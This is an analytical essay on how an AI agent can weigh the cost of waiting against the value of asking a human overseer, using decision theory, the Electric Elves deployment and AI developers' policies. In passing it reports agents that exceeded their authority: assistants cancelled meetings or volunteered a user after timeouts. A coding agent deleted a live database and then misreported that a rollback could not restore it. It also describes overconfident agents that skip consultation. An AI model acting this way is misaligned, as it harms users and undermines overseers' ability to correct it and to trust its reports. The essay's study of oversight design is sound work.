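Both conditions can easily fail. Suppose the office opens at eight and the backup line can't carry the daytime traffic, so the loss from delaying the fix rises from 0.5 an hour overnight to 5 an hour. An engineer who takes an hour on average to answer has about a 1% chance of answering in any given 36 seconds, so waiting gains 3.6 an hour in expected decision quality. This is more than the overnight loss but less than the daytime loss, so the agent should wait until eight and then apply the fix.

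The response rate is rarely constant either, since the engineer may have switched her phone off. The agent then learns something from silence, because each quiet hour makes it more likely that she never got the page. *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions*, a study of how long rats wait for a reward that may not come, uses a formula for this case. With its scaling factor set to one, the best time to give up is

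**τ × log[ C/(1 − C) × (R − κτ)/(κτ) ]**

where τ is the mean delay if the reward is coming, C is the probability that it is coming, R is its size and κ is the cost of waiting per unit of time. For the network agent R is 3.6 and κ is 0.5. If the engineer takes an hour on average when she gets the page, and there is a 90% chance that she got it, the agent should give up after about four hours. By then the chance that she is going to answer has fallen to 14%. At a 99% chance that she got the page, the limit is about 6.4 hours. Even a small doubt about whether the message arrived therefore turns an indefinite wait into a finite one.

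In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants were about three times as likely to quit at any moment when delays were heavy-tailed (most were short but a few were very long) as when delays were spread evenly. Quitting early makes sense with heavy-tailed delays, because a reward that hasn't come soon will probably take much longer. But the researchers attributed the difference to the higher rate of reward in the heavy-tailed setting, so the study isn't a clean test of whether people correctly judge the remaining wait from how long they have already waited.

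### When buying time is worthwhile

By Lemma 2, a D action, which buys the agent time, is worthwhile if and only if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the action itself costs. The action moves the agent back along the wait-cost curve, which saves nothing when every hour costs the same. An agent with a flat waiting cost of 0.5 an hour therefore has no reason to take a D action.

Postponing the work can help when the cost of waiting is about to jump. Suppose it is eight o'clock, the engineer hasn't answered, and the agent could ask staff to start at ten, which would keep the waiting cost at 0.5 an hour for two more hours. If she takes six minutes on average to answer, the postponement is worth only 0.45, because she would probably answer before the higher cost added up to much. If she takes an hour on average, it is worth 2.68. If she takes five hours, it is worth 0.36, because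 she probably won't answer within the two extra hours. If postponing costs 1, the agent should do it only when her average is an hour. Scerri and colleagues find the same pattern when waiting costs rise exponentially, with postponement most valuable when the chance of a response is neither very low nor very high.

The researchers show in Lemma 3 that no fixed number of D actions is always best. For any number, some combination of wait costs, response times and decision qualities makes exactly that many optimal. They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers with exponentially rising wait costs, and in 70% of cases the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. When costs rose very slowly, the agent usually just handed the decision to the best decision-maker. When they rose fast, it gave that decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then decided itself. Longer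 strategies were mostly useful when costs rose at rates between these extremes.

An agent can also keep working while it waits for a human. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is missing a requirement for its task. The agent can search for the requirement or ask a human, and it can keep searching after it asks. The best policy has two thresholds, one for the number of failed searches before the agent asks and one for the total number before it stops searching and just waits. In the paper's worked example, when the fee for submitting a question is small, the agent asks at once, then keeps searching while the human is unavailable until five searches have failed. When the fee is 8, it asks only after three failed searches.

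### Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed their model after the deployment of Electric Elves, a system of personal assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, went wrong. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one researcher. It rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations, and it contacted her through her workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm VII handheld computer. The most common hard decision was whether she would get to a meeting on time. She could usually judge this better than Friday could, but if Friday waited too long for her answer, everyone else was left in the meeting room not knowing whether to expect her.

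Response times depended on where the user was. Users answered a dialog box on their workstation in five minutes on average, but took an hour to answer a message on the Palm. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation.

The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask and when to act. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which wasted colleagues' time if the person never replied. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but when the system ran around the clock, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after its time limit ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, after a timeout forced it to rely on a rule it had learned from too few examples.

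Other failures had little to do with the time limit. One Friday agent cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

A fixed limit on how long the agent waits for the user works well when the agent's decision is about as good as the user's, and badly when the agent's is much worse. The researchers estimated that the two decisions were about equally valuable for some meetings, but that the user's was ten times as valuable for others. A five-minute limit is also too short for someone who takes an hour to answer.

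The replacement used a *Markov decision process*, a standard method for planning a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain. For each meeting, it worked out the best action in each of 2,800 situations, based on factors such as the user's location and how often Friday had already moved the meeting. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty. The replacement often postponed a meeting before asking the user, to give her time to answer, and took the decision back if she didn't answer.

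The formal model explains why Friday hardly ever waited indefinitely, despite the corollary to Lemma 1. The researchers assumed that the cost of keeping a room full of people waiting rises exponentially. For a small meeting with the user in her office, the expected utility was 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking her and then taking the decision back, and −277 for waiting indefinitely for her answer. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, it was 14.6 for both deciding alone and asking first, so asking gained nothing.

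About ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays without asking. None of the earlier disasters happened again. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later drew lessons from the project about autonomy, privacy and social norms. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and moved the meeting.

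This is good evidence that, in an office, planning for the possibility that a user won't answer works better than setting a fixed limit on how long the agent waits. But the two versions also differed in how they made decisions. The second treated any answer from a user as correct, so the deployment doesn't show how an overseer who is both slow and fallible changes the result. Users could also forbid Friday from acting alone in situations they chose, such as the five minutes before a meeting, which may have prevented some mistakes.

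The researchers then varied the penalties and counted the situations in which Friday planned to ask the user. As the penalty for postponing a meeting increased, this number rose and then fell. Friday could decide by itself when the penalty was low, because a wrong postponement did little harm, and when it was high, because it could be confident that it shouldn't postpone. It asked most often in between, where it was unsure which choice was right.

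Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect for a different reason. When the penalty was high, Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because the delay would have outweighed the benefit of a better decision. Friday also asked in fewer situations when the user took longer to respond, with a fairly sharp drop at a point that depended on the penalty for contacting the user. These counts give every situation in the plan equal weight, so they don't show how often Friday would ask in practice.

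Scerri and colleagues left two complications for later work. A user with many decisions to make is less likely to answer any one of them promptly. Also, if Friday could reverse an action, it could act first and let the user undo it.

### What an agent does after a timeout

Recent agent systems have mostly avoided the rule that failed in Electric Elves, which let the agent decide if the user did not respond. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that stores its proposed action and pauses until the user responds, however long that takes. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), if a request is not answered in time, the system cancels the action or keeps it on hold, depending on the organisation's settings. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes teams of agents in which a question that is not answered in time stays open and goes to a supervisor, who can seek clarification, reassign the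 work or change the plan so that it no longer needs the answer.

These defaults protect against bad actions that nobody approved, but they can also give an agent less reason to ask when asking is optional. Suppose the engineer takes an hour on average to reply. If the system cancels the fix after five minutes of silence, asking is worth about −0.03 to the network agent, compared with 4 for acting without asking. If the system waits eight hours, asking is worth 6.5. A designer who wants the system to treat silence as a refusal therefore has to allow enough time for an answer or require approval for the actions that matter, as *A Unified Policy Architecture* does for irreversible ones.

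Setting a sensible limit requires knowing how long people take to respond. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring approval latency for agents that need permission. For more autonomous agents that hand over to a human, it recommends measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. It treats approval latency, along with how often reviewers reject or edit proposals, as evidence of whether human approval is effective. A very short response time is good when waiting does harm, but it may also mean that the overseer approved the request without reading it.

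## Actions that cannot be undone

Scerri and colleagues left open the case in which an agent can reverse its actions. If the network agent keeps a copy of the old configuration, it can apply the fix at two in the morning, leave the engineer a report, and restore the old settings if she objects. With this approach, called *acting first*, a good fix starts working immediately and the engineer can still veto it, but a bad fix does some damage before she sees it.

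Suppose her answers are perfect, she takes six hours on average, and reading a report costs her the same 0.6 as answering a question. Both policies then end with the same settings on the network, and they differ in only two costs. Asking first costs the wait, which is 0.5 × 6 = 3. Acting first costs 0.1 × K, where K is the loss from a bad fix that undoing it can't recover. If p is the agent's confidence in the fix, acting first is better when

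**(1 − p) × K < w × (mean response time)**

At 90% confidence, acting first is better than asking first only if K, the loss that remains after a bad fix is undone, is under 30. A bad fix that stays in place loses 50, so undoing it has to recover more than 20. If K is 10, acting first is worth 7.4, asking first is worth 5.4, and applying the fix without telling anyone is worth 4.

| Probability that the fix is right | Acting first is better than asking if the unrecovered loss is under |
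|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 60 (more than a bad fix can lose) |

An agent that is only 50% sure would leave the fault alone if it couldn't get an answer. If it can get one, it may still act before the answer arrives, provided that undoing the fix recovers nearly everything.

The limit of 30 is based on a fixed K, but a bad fix usually does more damage the longer it stays. If the damage grows by k an hour until the engineer objects, her response time cancels out of the inequality. Acting first is then better if k is under 5 an hour, however slowly she responds, at least until the damage reaches its maximum of 50.

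The benefit of acting first also depends on her reading the report. It is easier to put off reading a report of something already done than to put off answering a question that is holding up the work. If K is 10 and she would answer every question, acting first is better than asking only if she reads at least 41% of the reports.

The agent also has to know what it can undo. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database and told him that a rollback couldn't restore it. He tried the rollback and it worked. The opposite mistake, believing in a backup that doesn't exist, would be worse for an agent that acts first. If the agent thinks K is 10 when it is 50, it expects 7.4 but gets 3.4.

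Making an action reversible is worth some effort. If a snapshot of the old configuration cuts K from 50 to 5, the agent's best option changes from asking, which has a value of 5.4, to acting first, which has a value of 7.9. The snapshot is therefore worth up to 2.5.

### The irreversibility effect

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner who must decide whether to permanently develop a natural area before learning more about its worth. A planner who relies on current expected values and ignores what they could still learn will choose the irreversible option too often. Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. An option that keeps choices open gains value when more information is still to come, which is known as the *irreversibility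 effect*.

The network fix illustrates this if it cannot be undone. An agent that ignores the answer the engineer will give expects 4 from acting now and 1 from waiting six hours and then acting anyway, so it acts now. An agent that takes the answer into account expects 9 − 3 = 6 from waiting, before subtracting the query cost, so it waits. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*. Here it is 6 − 1 = 5, the same as the value of the engineer's answer in the off-switch game. Both agents maximise expected utility, and neither is risk-averse.

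Being able to undo an action weakens the effect because the human's answer keeps some of its value after the agent has acted. The answer is worth 5 to an agent that waited and 0.1 × (50 − K) to one that acted first. At K = 30, it is worth 2 to the agent that acted first, and the difference of 3 equals the loss from waiting.

### Waiting as an option

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) treats a chance to invest as a financial option, a right to buy something later at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so a project has to earn back its cost plus the value of the option.

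Their introductory example is a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth a net $600, so it passes the usual test of investing in anything with a positive net value. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 today.

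The size of the good outcome doesn't affect whether waiting is better. If the higher price were $400 instead of $300, both plans would be worth $500 more, and waiting would still be ahead by $173. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). The principle also holds for the network agent, because the engineer's answer is worth 5 whether a good fix brings 10 or 100.

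When the project's value V changes continually and at random, Dixit and Pindyck's rule is to pay the cost I only once

**V > I × β/(β − 1)**

with

**β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]**

where r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value, and δ is the yearly income, as a share of that value, that the investor forgoes by waiting. With r and δ both at 4%, the project must be worth 1.42 times its cost at a volatility of 10%, twice its cost at 20%, and 3.73 times its cost at 40%. If δ rises to 8%, the multiple at 20% volatility falls from 2 to 1.39. So more uncertainty favours waiting, and a higher cost of waiting favours going ahead.

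An investor in this model learns just by letting time pass, but the network agent usually doesn't. If it holds the fix back and never pages the engineer, it pays for the backup line and has no more information at eight o'clock than it had at two. Waiting without asking makes sense only when the information will arrive anyway, for instance if the morning's traffic would show whether the misconfigured policy was deliberate.

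### When the effect fails

The prospect of better information can favour either holding back or committing now. Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a test for when it favours each. For a yes-or-no commitment, the test amounts to plotting the gain from committing now against the belief the agent will hold once the information arrives. Better information favours holding back if the curve is concave (bends downwards) and committing if it is convex (bends upwards). If the curve is neither, better information can favour either choice.

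If the final belief is p, committing to an irreversible network fix is worth 60p − 50, and holding back is worth the larger of 60p − 50 and 0. Ignoring the loss from waiting, the gain from committing rather than holding back is therefore the smaller of 60p − 50 and 0. This gain rises with p until it reaches zero and then stays flat, so it is concave in p and the irreversibility effect holds.

Now suppose the agent needs a technician on site at eight to apply the fix, and has to book one tonight for a non-refundable fee of 5. If no answer is coming, the fix is worth only 4, so the agent doesn't book. If the engineer will have answered by eight, the fix is worth 9, so the agent books. The agent makes this irreversible payment only because it expects an answer, which would be useless without the technician.

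The effect can also fail when the agent learns by acting. Suppose the fix applies to 50 identical sites, cannot be reversed at any of them, and can be tested by trying it at one. For an agent that is 50% sure the fix is right, the trial alone has an expected utility of −0.4. But half the time the trial shows that the fix is right, and applying it at the other 49 sites then adds 9.8, so the whole plan has an expected utility of 4.5. An agent that refused every irreversible step with negative expected utility would leave the fault alone and get 0.

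Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even a simple model of climate change doesn't satisfy the conditions of Epstein's theorem. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether the prospect of better climate science is a reason to cut emissions more or less now.

### Doing nothing can be irreversible too

So far, leaving the fault alone has kept every choice open. Suppose instead that at eight o'clock the fault will corrupt a day's records, for a loss of 20, unless someone has dealt with it. The engineer would repair the fault by hand if she vetoed the agent's fix. She is equally likely to answer at any moment and takes six hours on average, so there is a 63% chance that she answers in time. If the agent may not act without her approval, asking is worth

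**0.63 × 9 − 0.37 × 20 ≈ −1.7**

before the query and waiting costs, whereas acting at once is worth 4. If the deadline did no damage, asking would be worth 5.7. A loss of more than about 4.6 at the deadline is enough to make asking the worse choice.

A rule against irreversible actions doesn't help the agent choose here, because both options can do permanent damage. The agent has to compare the permanent losses, weighted by their probabilities, or find a temporary measure that prevents both losses, such as copying the records before eight.

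### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says that stopping to wait for a human can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing useful work in the meantime. But it also wants Claude to be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, because the moment just before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

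This is close to the inequality at the start of the section. Working in the meantime lowers w, making choices reversible lowers K, and a destructive action is one with a high K. Anthropic also prefers Claude to raise doubts before starting a task rather than abandon it halfway, because unfinished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting, which means stopping partway can itself be irreversible.

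In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguished two ways a model can cause harm by accident. The model may misunderstand what the user wants, in which case it should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's goals and ask questions where appropriate. In effect, it should ask when the value of information is high. Or it may understand the task but carry it out badly, and controlling side effects limits that damage. In the same version, OpenAI told models to err on the side of caution when a user's goals are unclear and to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

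OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The spec also has a new section on human oversight. Under this section, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI concedes that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

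In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism was that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. In deciding whether to pause, the hard cases are those near the threshold. Under almost any rule, an agent would ask before wiping a server and rename a draft without asking. But when the unrecovered loss is 25 or 35 and the wait is six hours, the decision depends on how much the wait matters, and neither company gives figures for that.

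Both companies seem to want more caution about irreversible harm than the inequality implies. An agent that is 99% sure of a fix it can't undo expects to lose 0.5 by acting and 3 by waiting six hours, so the inequality favors acting. Anthropic's advice about destructive actions suggests a pause. The extra caution makes sense if the agent's confidence is unreliable. If such fixes succeed only 90% of the time, acting loses 5 on average, and pausing saves 2. If the 99% is accurate, pausing wastes 2.5. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 56% chance that the agent is that overconfident. If an engineer answers in an hour, waiting loses 0.5, no more than acting does even if the 99% is accurate, so pausing is worthwhile if there is any chance that the agent is overconfident.

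Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. This means the decision doesn't rest entirely on this kind of calculation. The value-of-information agent described earlier has no such commitment, so overconfidence could stop it from ever asking.

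## Choosing how much to learn from the overseer

In the earlier sections, the engineer gives one kind of answer at a fixed cost, and the agent chooses only whether to ask. A real agent can often choose what to ask as well. It can ask her whether the policy sounds familiar, which takes her ten seconds, or ask her to read the whole change. *Rational inattention* is the theory of agents who choose how much to learn when learning is costly. The economist Christopher Sims developed it in papers from 1998 and 2003 to explain why economic variables are slow to change. In the version used here, the agent can choose any signal, however vague or detailed, and the cost depends only on how much uncertainty the signal removes.

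### Entropy and the price of information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

**H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)**

and its unit is the *nat*. An agent that is 50% sure of its fix has an entropy of 0.693 nats, one that is 90% sure has 0.325, and one that is certain has none.

The *mutual information* between a signal and the outcome is the average fall in entropy when the signal arrives. Suppose the engineer judges 90% of fixes correctly. She approves 82% of the time, which leaves the agent 98.8% sure that the fix is good, with an entropy of 0.066. She vetoes the other 18%, which leaves the agent 50% sure, with an entropy of 0.693. Her answer therefore lowers entropy from 0.325 to an average of 0.179, so it carries 0.146 nats. If λ is the price of one nat, the answer costs 0.146λ. It is worth 3.6 to the agent, so the agent should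 buy it if λ is below about 24.6.

One reason to measure the cost of information this way is that, as Matějka and McKay point out in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, it is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions an agent would need if it chose them well. Learning for certain whether the network fix is right takes about 0.47 of a question. An agent can't ask a fraction of a question, but if it has many fixes to check, it can get close to that average per fix by asking about several at once.

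### How closely the agent consults

Matějka and McKay proved in 2015 how such an agent chooses. With two options, acting for a payoff of U and not acting for a payoff of 0, the rule is

**P(act, given U) = P × e^(U/λ) / (P × e^(U/λ) + 1 − P)**

P is the overall probability that the agent acts, averaged over the possible values of U. For a given U, the agent's odds of acting are its overall odds multiplied by e^(U/λ). At λ = 20, a good fix multiplies the odds by 1.65 and a bad one by 0.08.

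P is part of the solution, and usually has to be found numerically. With only two outcomes there is a formula. For the network fix, as long as the agent consults at all,

**P = 0.9/(1 − e^(−50/λ)) − 0.1/(e^(10/λ) − 1)**

| Price per nat (λ) | Good fixes that go ahead | Bad fixes that go ahead | Nats bought | Payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3% | 0.03% | 0.279 | 7.45 |
| 10 | 93.8% | 3.6% | 0.202 | 6.24 |
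| 20 | 88.7% | 28% | 0.085 | 4.88 |
| 40 | 92.8% | 74% | 0.014 | 4.09 |
| 55 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 4 |

The agent gives up accuracy gradually as the price rises. At moderate prices it blocks some good fixes, because a cheap signal that catches bad fixes also flags some good ones. At high prices it mostly does what it would have done anyway, so more good and bad fixes go ahead.

Only the ratio of U to λ appears in the rule, so doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as halving λ. The agent therefore consults the overseer more closely when more is at stake. At λ = 20 it lets 28% of bad fixes through, but it would let through 3.6% if a good fix brought 20 and a bad one lost 100.

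Setting P to one half and λ to β gives Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula for a noisily rational human. An overseer could therefore err less when the stakes are high because they find it worthwhile to pay more attention.

### When the agent doesn't consult at all

Matějka and McKay note that an agent may choose to learn nothing even when λ is finite. Caplin, Dean and Leahy published an exact test for this in 2019, which Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, proves again by another route and extends to infinitely many options. Take any proposed set of overall choice probabilities. For each option, compute

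**E[ e^(payoff of the option/λ) / (average of e^(payoff/λ) over all options, weighted by those probabilities) ]**

The proposal is optimal if and only if this value is at most 1 for every option and exactly 1 for those the agent ever chooses.

Now propose that the agent always acts, so P = 1. The weighted average is then just e^(U/λ). The expression for acting equals 1, as it should. Not acting has a payoff of 0, so its numerator is 1, and the condition becomes

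**E[e^(−U/λ)] ≤ 1**

The agent acts without asking if and only if this holds. For the network fix it reads

**0.9 × e^(−10/λ) + 0.1 × e^(50/λ) ≤ 1**

At λ = 20 the left side is 1.76, so the agent consults. At λ = 100 it is 0.98, so the agent doesn't. The two sides are equal at λ ≈ 54.

At that point the formula gives a bad fix 2.5 times its real probability and a good fix 0.83 times. The weight on a loss grows exponentially with its size, so the cut-off is very sensitive to rare disasters. Suppose a bad fix is ten times rarer and ten times worse, with a 1% chance of losing 500, and a good fix gains 9.09, which keeps the expected gain at 9. The expected loss is still 5 and a perfect answer is still worth 5, but the cut-off rises from 54 to about 470.

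If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the condition simplifies to λ ≥ s²/(2m). For the network fix, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18, the cut-off is 40.5. The two-outcome version has the same mean and standard deviation, but its cut-off is 54 because it is lopsided, with an unlikely large loss and a likely small gain. If the probability of very large losses falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, the left side of the original condition is infinite for every λ, so the agent always consults a little.

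Overconfidence does the same harm here as before. At λ = 20, an agent that is wrongly 99% sure never checks, because its cut-off is 12.4.

### A menu instead of any signal

The choice rule and the test for never consulting are theorems about a decision-maker who can choose any signal, with a penalty proportional to the entropy it removes. Applying them to oversight requires two more assumptions, which the theorems don't support: that an overseer can supply whatever signal the agent wants, and that her effort is proportional to the entropy she removes.

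The first assumption matters a lot near the cut-off. If the engineer is equally accurate on good and bad fixes, as in the earlier threshold, her answer is worth nothing until she is right 64.3% of the time. A rationally inattentive agent faces no such minimum because it can choose a signal that focuses on detecting bad fixes. At λ = 10, it chooses one that catches 96.4% of bad fixes and approves 93.8% of good ones, since approving a bad fix costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Just below λ = 54, it chooses only a rare, weak warning that lowers its confidence in the fix from 90% to about 75%. It is hard to see how an agent could request such a warning from an engineer.

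An approval system usually offers the agent only a few kinds of answer. With this restriction, the agent stops asking much sooner, even if the penalty for information is still λ per nat.

| Answers on offer | The agent stops asking at λ of about |
|---|---|
| Any signal | 54 |
| Equally accurate on good and bad fixes, at any accuracy | 31 |
| A veto only when the engineer is certain, for any share of bad fixes | 22 |
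| A perfect answer only | 15 |

A fixed charge has a similar effect. At λ = 40 the best possible consultation adds 0.09 to the agent's payoff, so any fixed charge above 0.09 outweighs it. If any contact with the engineer costs 0.6 on top of the price per nat, the agent stops asking at a λ of about 24, even when it can choose any signal. The cut-off of 54 is therefore best read as an upper limit.

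### Does entropy measure an overseer's effort?

The second assumption looks weaker. Under entropy pricing, learning for certain whether a fix is right costs 0.693λ if the agent is 50% sure of it and 0.008λ if the agent is 99.9% sure. Yet the engineer does the same check in both cases, because her effort depends on the configuration she is reading and not on how confident the agent was beforehand.

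In *The Cost of Information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) distinguish the cost of processing information, such as the effort of reading a newspaper, from the cost of producing it, such as the effort of reporting the news. Entropy was meant to measure the first, and they want to measure the second. An engineer who has to investigate is producing information, while one who already knows about the deliberate exception only has to pass it on.

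They assume constant marginal costs. Two independent signals cost the sum of their prices, and a signal that arrives half the time costs half as much. Together with two technical conditions, this determines the cost function up to its coefficients. When there are two possibilities, good and bad, the cost is

**β₁ × D(good, bad) + β₂ × D(bad, good)**

D(good, bad) is the average log-likelihood ratio of "good" to "bad" when the fix is good, which measures how strongly the evidence favors "good". D(bad, good) is the same measure for "bad" over "good" when the fix is bad. For an engineer who judges both kinds of fix with accuracy q, the cost is (β₁ + β₂) × (2q − 1) × ln(q/(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 1.

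Entropy costs grow much less than constant marginal costs as an agent approaches certainty. Pomatto and colleagues consider a coin that comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Under entropy costs, one flip costs 0.19λ, while infinitely many flips, which reveal the bias for certain, cost only 0.69λ. An agent that faced entropy costs when learning opinions could become certain of them at little cost, but under constant marginal costs it would never choose to learn enough to be certain.

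The Pomatto cost makes a bigger difference for rare disasters. Under it, the cost of a signal doesn't depend on the agent's prior belief, and the benefit depends only on the expected gain from good fixes and the expected loss from bad ones, which are 9 and 5 in the network example. So a 10% chance of losing 50 and a 1% chance of losing 500 give exactly the same cut-off, whereas the entropy cost gave cut-offs of 54 and 470. The entropy cost gives special protection against rare, large losses because it assigns a low cost to questions about unlikely events.

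For the same reason, a confident agent stops asking far sooner. The next table again uses payoffs of +10 and −50, and sets β₁ and β₂ both to β. β₁ and β₂ have different units, so only the changes down each column are comparable.

| Probability that the fix is right | Entropy cut-off (λ) | Constant-marginal-cost cut-off (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 12.4 | 0.088 |
| 0.999 | 7.6 | 0.0059 |

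As confidence rises from 90% to 99.9%, the entropy cut-off falls by a factor of seven and the cut-off in the second column by a factor of more than 400. The second column gives designers much less reason to hope that an increasingly reliable agent will keep checking with people, and it is probably more realistic for an engineer who has to investigate.

After this change, the agent still acts without asking when the price is above a certain level, and multiplying all payoffs by ten still has the same effect as dividing the price by ten.

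With two coefficients, proving a fix bad can also be harder or easier than proving it good. Pomatto and colleagues use Karl Popper's example of the claim that all swans are white, which one black swan refutes but no number of white ones can prove. Similarly, an engineer may be able to veto a fix as soon as she remembers one case where it fails, but confirming that there are no such cases could take her all night.

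### Faults that look like good fixes

Entropy also doesn't account for how similar two situations are. In an experiment where people see 100 red and blue dots and say which colour is more common, an entropy-based model predicts that they will be right as often with 51 blue dots as with 99, because the reward for a correct answer is the same. In practice, accuracy rises smoothly as the difference grows. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, argue that the theorems behind mutual information in communications engineering don't obviously justify using it to measure attention. They group similar states into *neighbourhoods* and measure the attention needed to tell apart states in the same neighbourhood.

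The paper's running example is a buyer who can accept a security of uncertain value or reject it for a payoff of 0, much as the agent chooses between acting and not acting. When the cost of information is based on entropy, any two equally likely asset values are equally hard to distinguish, whereas the paper's cost function makes close values harder to distinguish than distant ones.

With one neighbourhood, the basic version of the neighbourhood-based cost is the same as entropy, so nothing changes for a fix that is either good or bad. But suppose half of the bad fixes are obviously bad and the other half look just like good ones. Entropy pricing still gives a cut-off of 54, because the payoffs and their probabilities are the same. If only the good and the subtly bad fixes share a neighbourhood, spotting the obvious faults is free, so the agent always does it. It stops looking for the subtle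 ones once the price per nat within that neighbourhood exceeds about 26. Above that price, the agent would still consult its overseer but would let through the failures that she would find hardest to see.

Exact conditions under which the agent never consults the overseer are harder to derive when the cost of learning depends on how similar the possible states are. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) derives conditions of the same kind for a wider family of costs. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019), which allows some states to be harder to tell apart than others, gives no conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

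### How people respond to higher stakes

In Sims's 2003 version, the agent has a limited capacity for information rather than a fixed price for it, and λ is the *shadow price*, meaning what a little more capacity would be worth. The agent can use information up to the limit without giving anything up, so if it has a single decision to make, it consults the overseer whenever an answer could change that decision. Higher stakes don't make it learn more, though they do in Matějka and McKay's version, where the price is constant.

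*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) tests the fixed-capacity version on data from earlier experiments. In one, by Dean and Neligh, people saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize. As that chance increased, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%, which a fixed capacity can't explain. Most of the other tasks showed the same pattern, but higher rewards made no clear difference when people judged the size of an angle.

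These figures also fit entropy pricing poorly. Under the choice rule, the log-odds of a right answer should rise in proportion to the reward. Someone who is 67% accurate for a 5% chance of the prize should therefore be over 99% accurate for a 40% chance, but the participants were only 71% accurate. The Pomatto cost, fitted to the same starting point, predicts about 95%. The data pool many people, some of whom may have been near their limit, and pooling flattens the curve, but the gap is still large. Hébert and Woodford report that Dean and Neligh got a better fit from neighbourhood costs with an extra parameter for how steeply the cost rises.

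If overseers are like these participants, they check only slightly more carefully when more is at stake. An agent that used the entropy formula to predict its engineer's accuracy on a dangerous change from her record on routine ones would trust her approval too much.

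## Asking again, and asking less as the agent learns

The network agent can page more than one engineer. Ignoring delay for now, suppose each engineer judges 80% of fixes correctly (q = 0.8), makes mistakes independently of the others, and costs 0.6 to ask. If the first engineer says no, the agent's confidence drops from 90% to 69%, below the 83% at which acting breaks even. If the agent stops there, it doesn't apply the fix and gets 0. A second engineer has a 62% chance of saying yes, which would restore the agent's confidence to 90% and make the fix worth 4 again. Asking her is therefore worth 0.615 × 4, or about 2.46, before the cost of 0.6, so the agent should ask.

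If the first engineer says yes, the agent's confidence rises to 97.3%. A "no" from the second would only bring it back to 90%, and the agent would still apply the fix, so it has no reason to ask her.

The figure of 2.46 depends on the second answer being new evidence. If the second engineer sometimes just repeats the first one's answer, the value shrinks in proportion, and it falls below 0.6 once she does so more than 76% of the time.

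### When to stop asking

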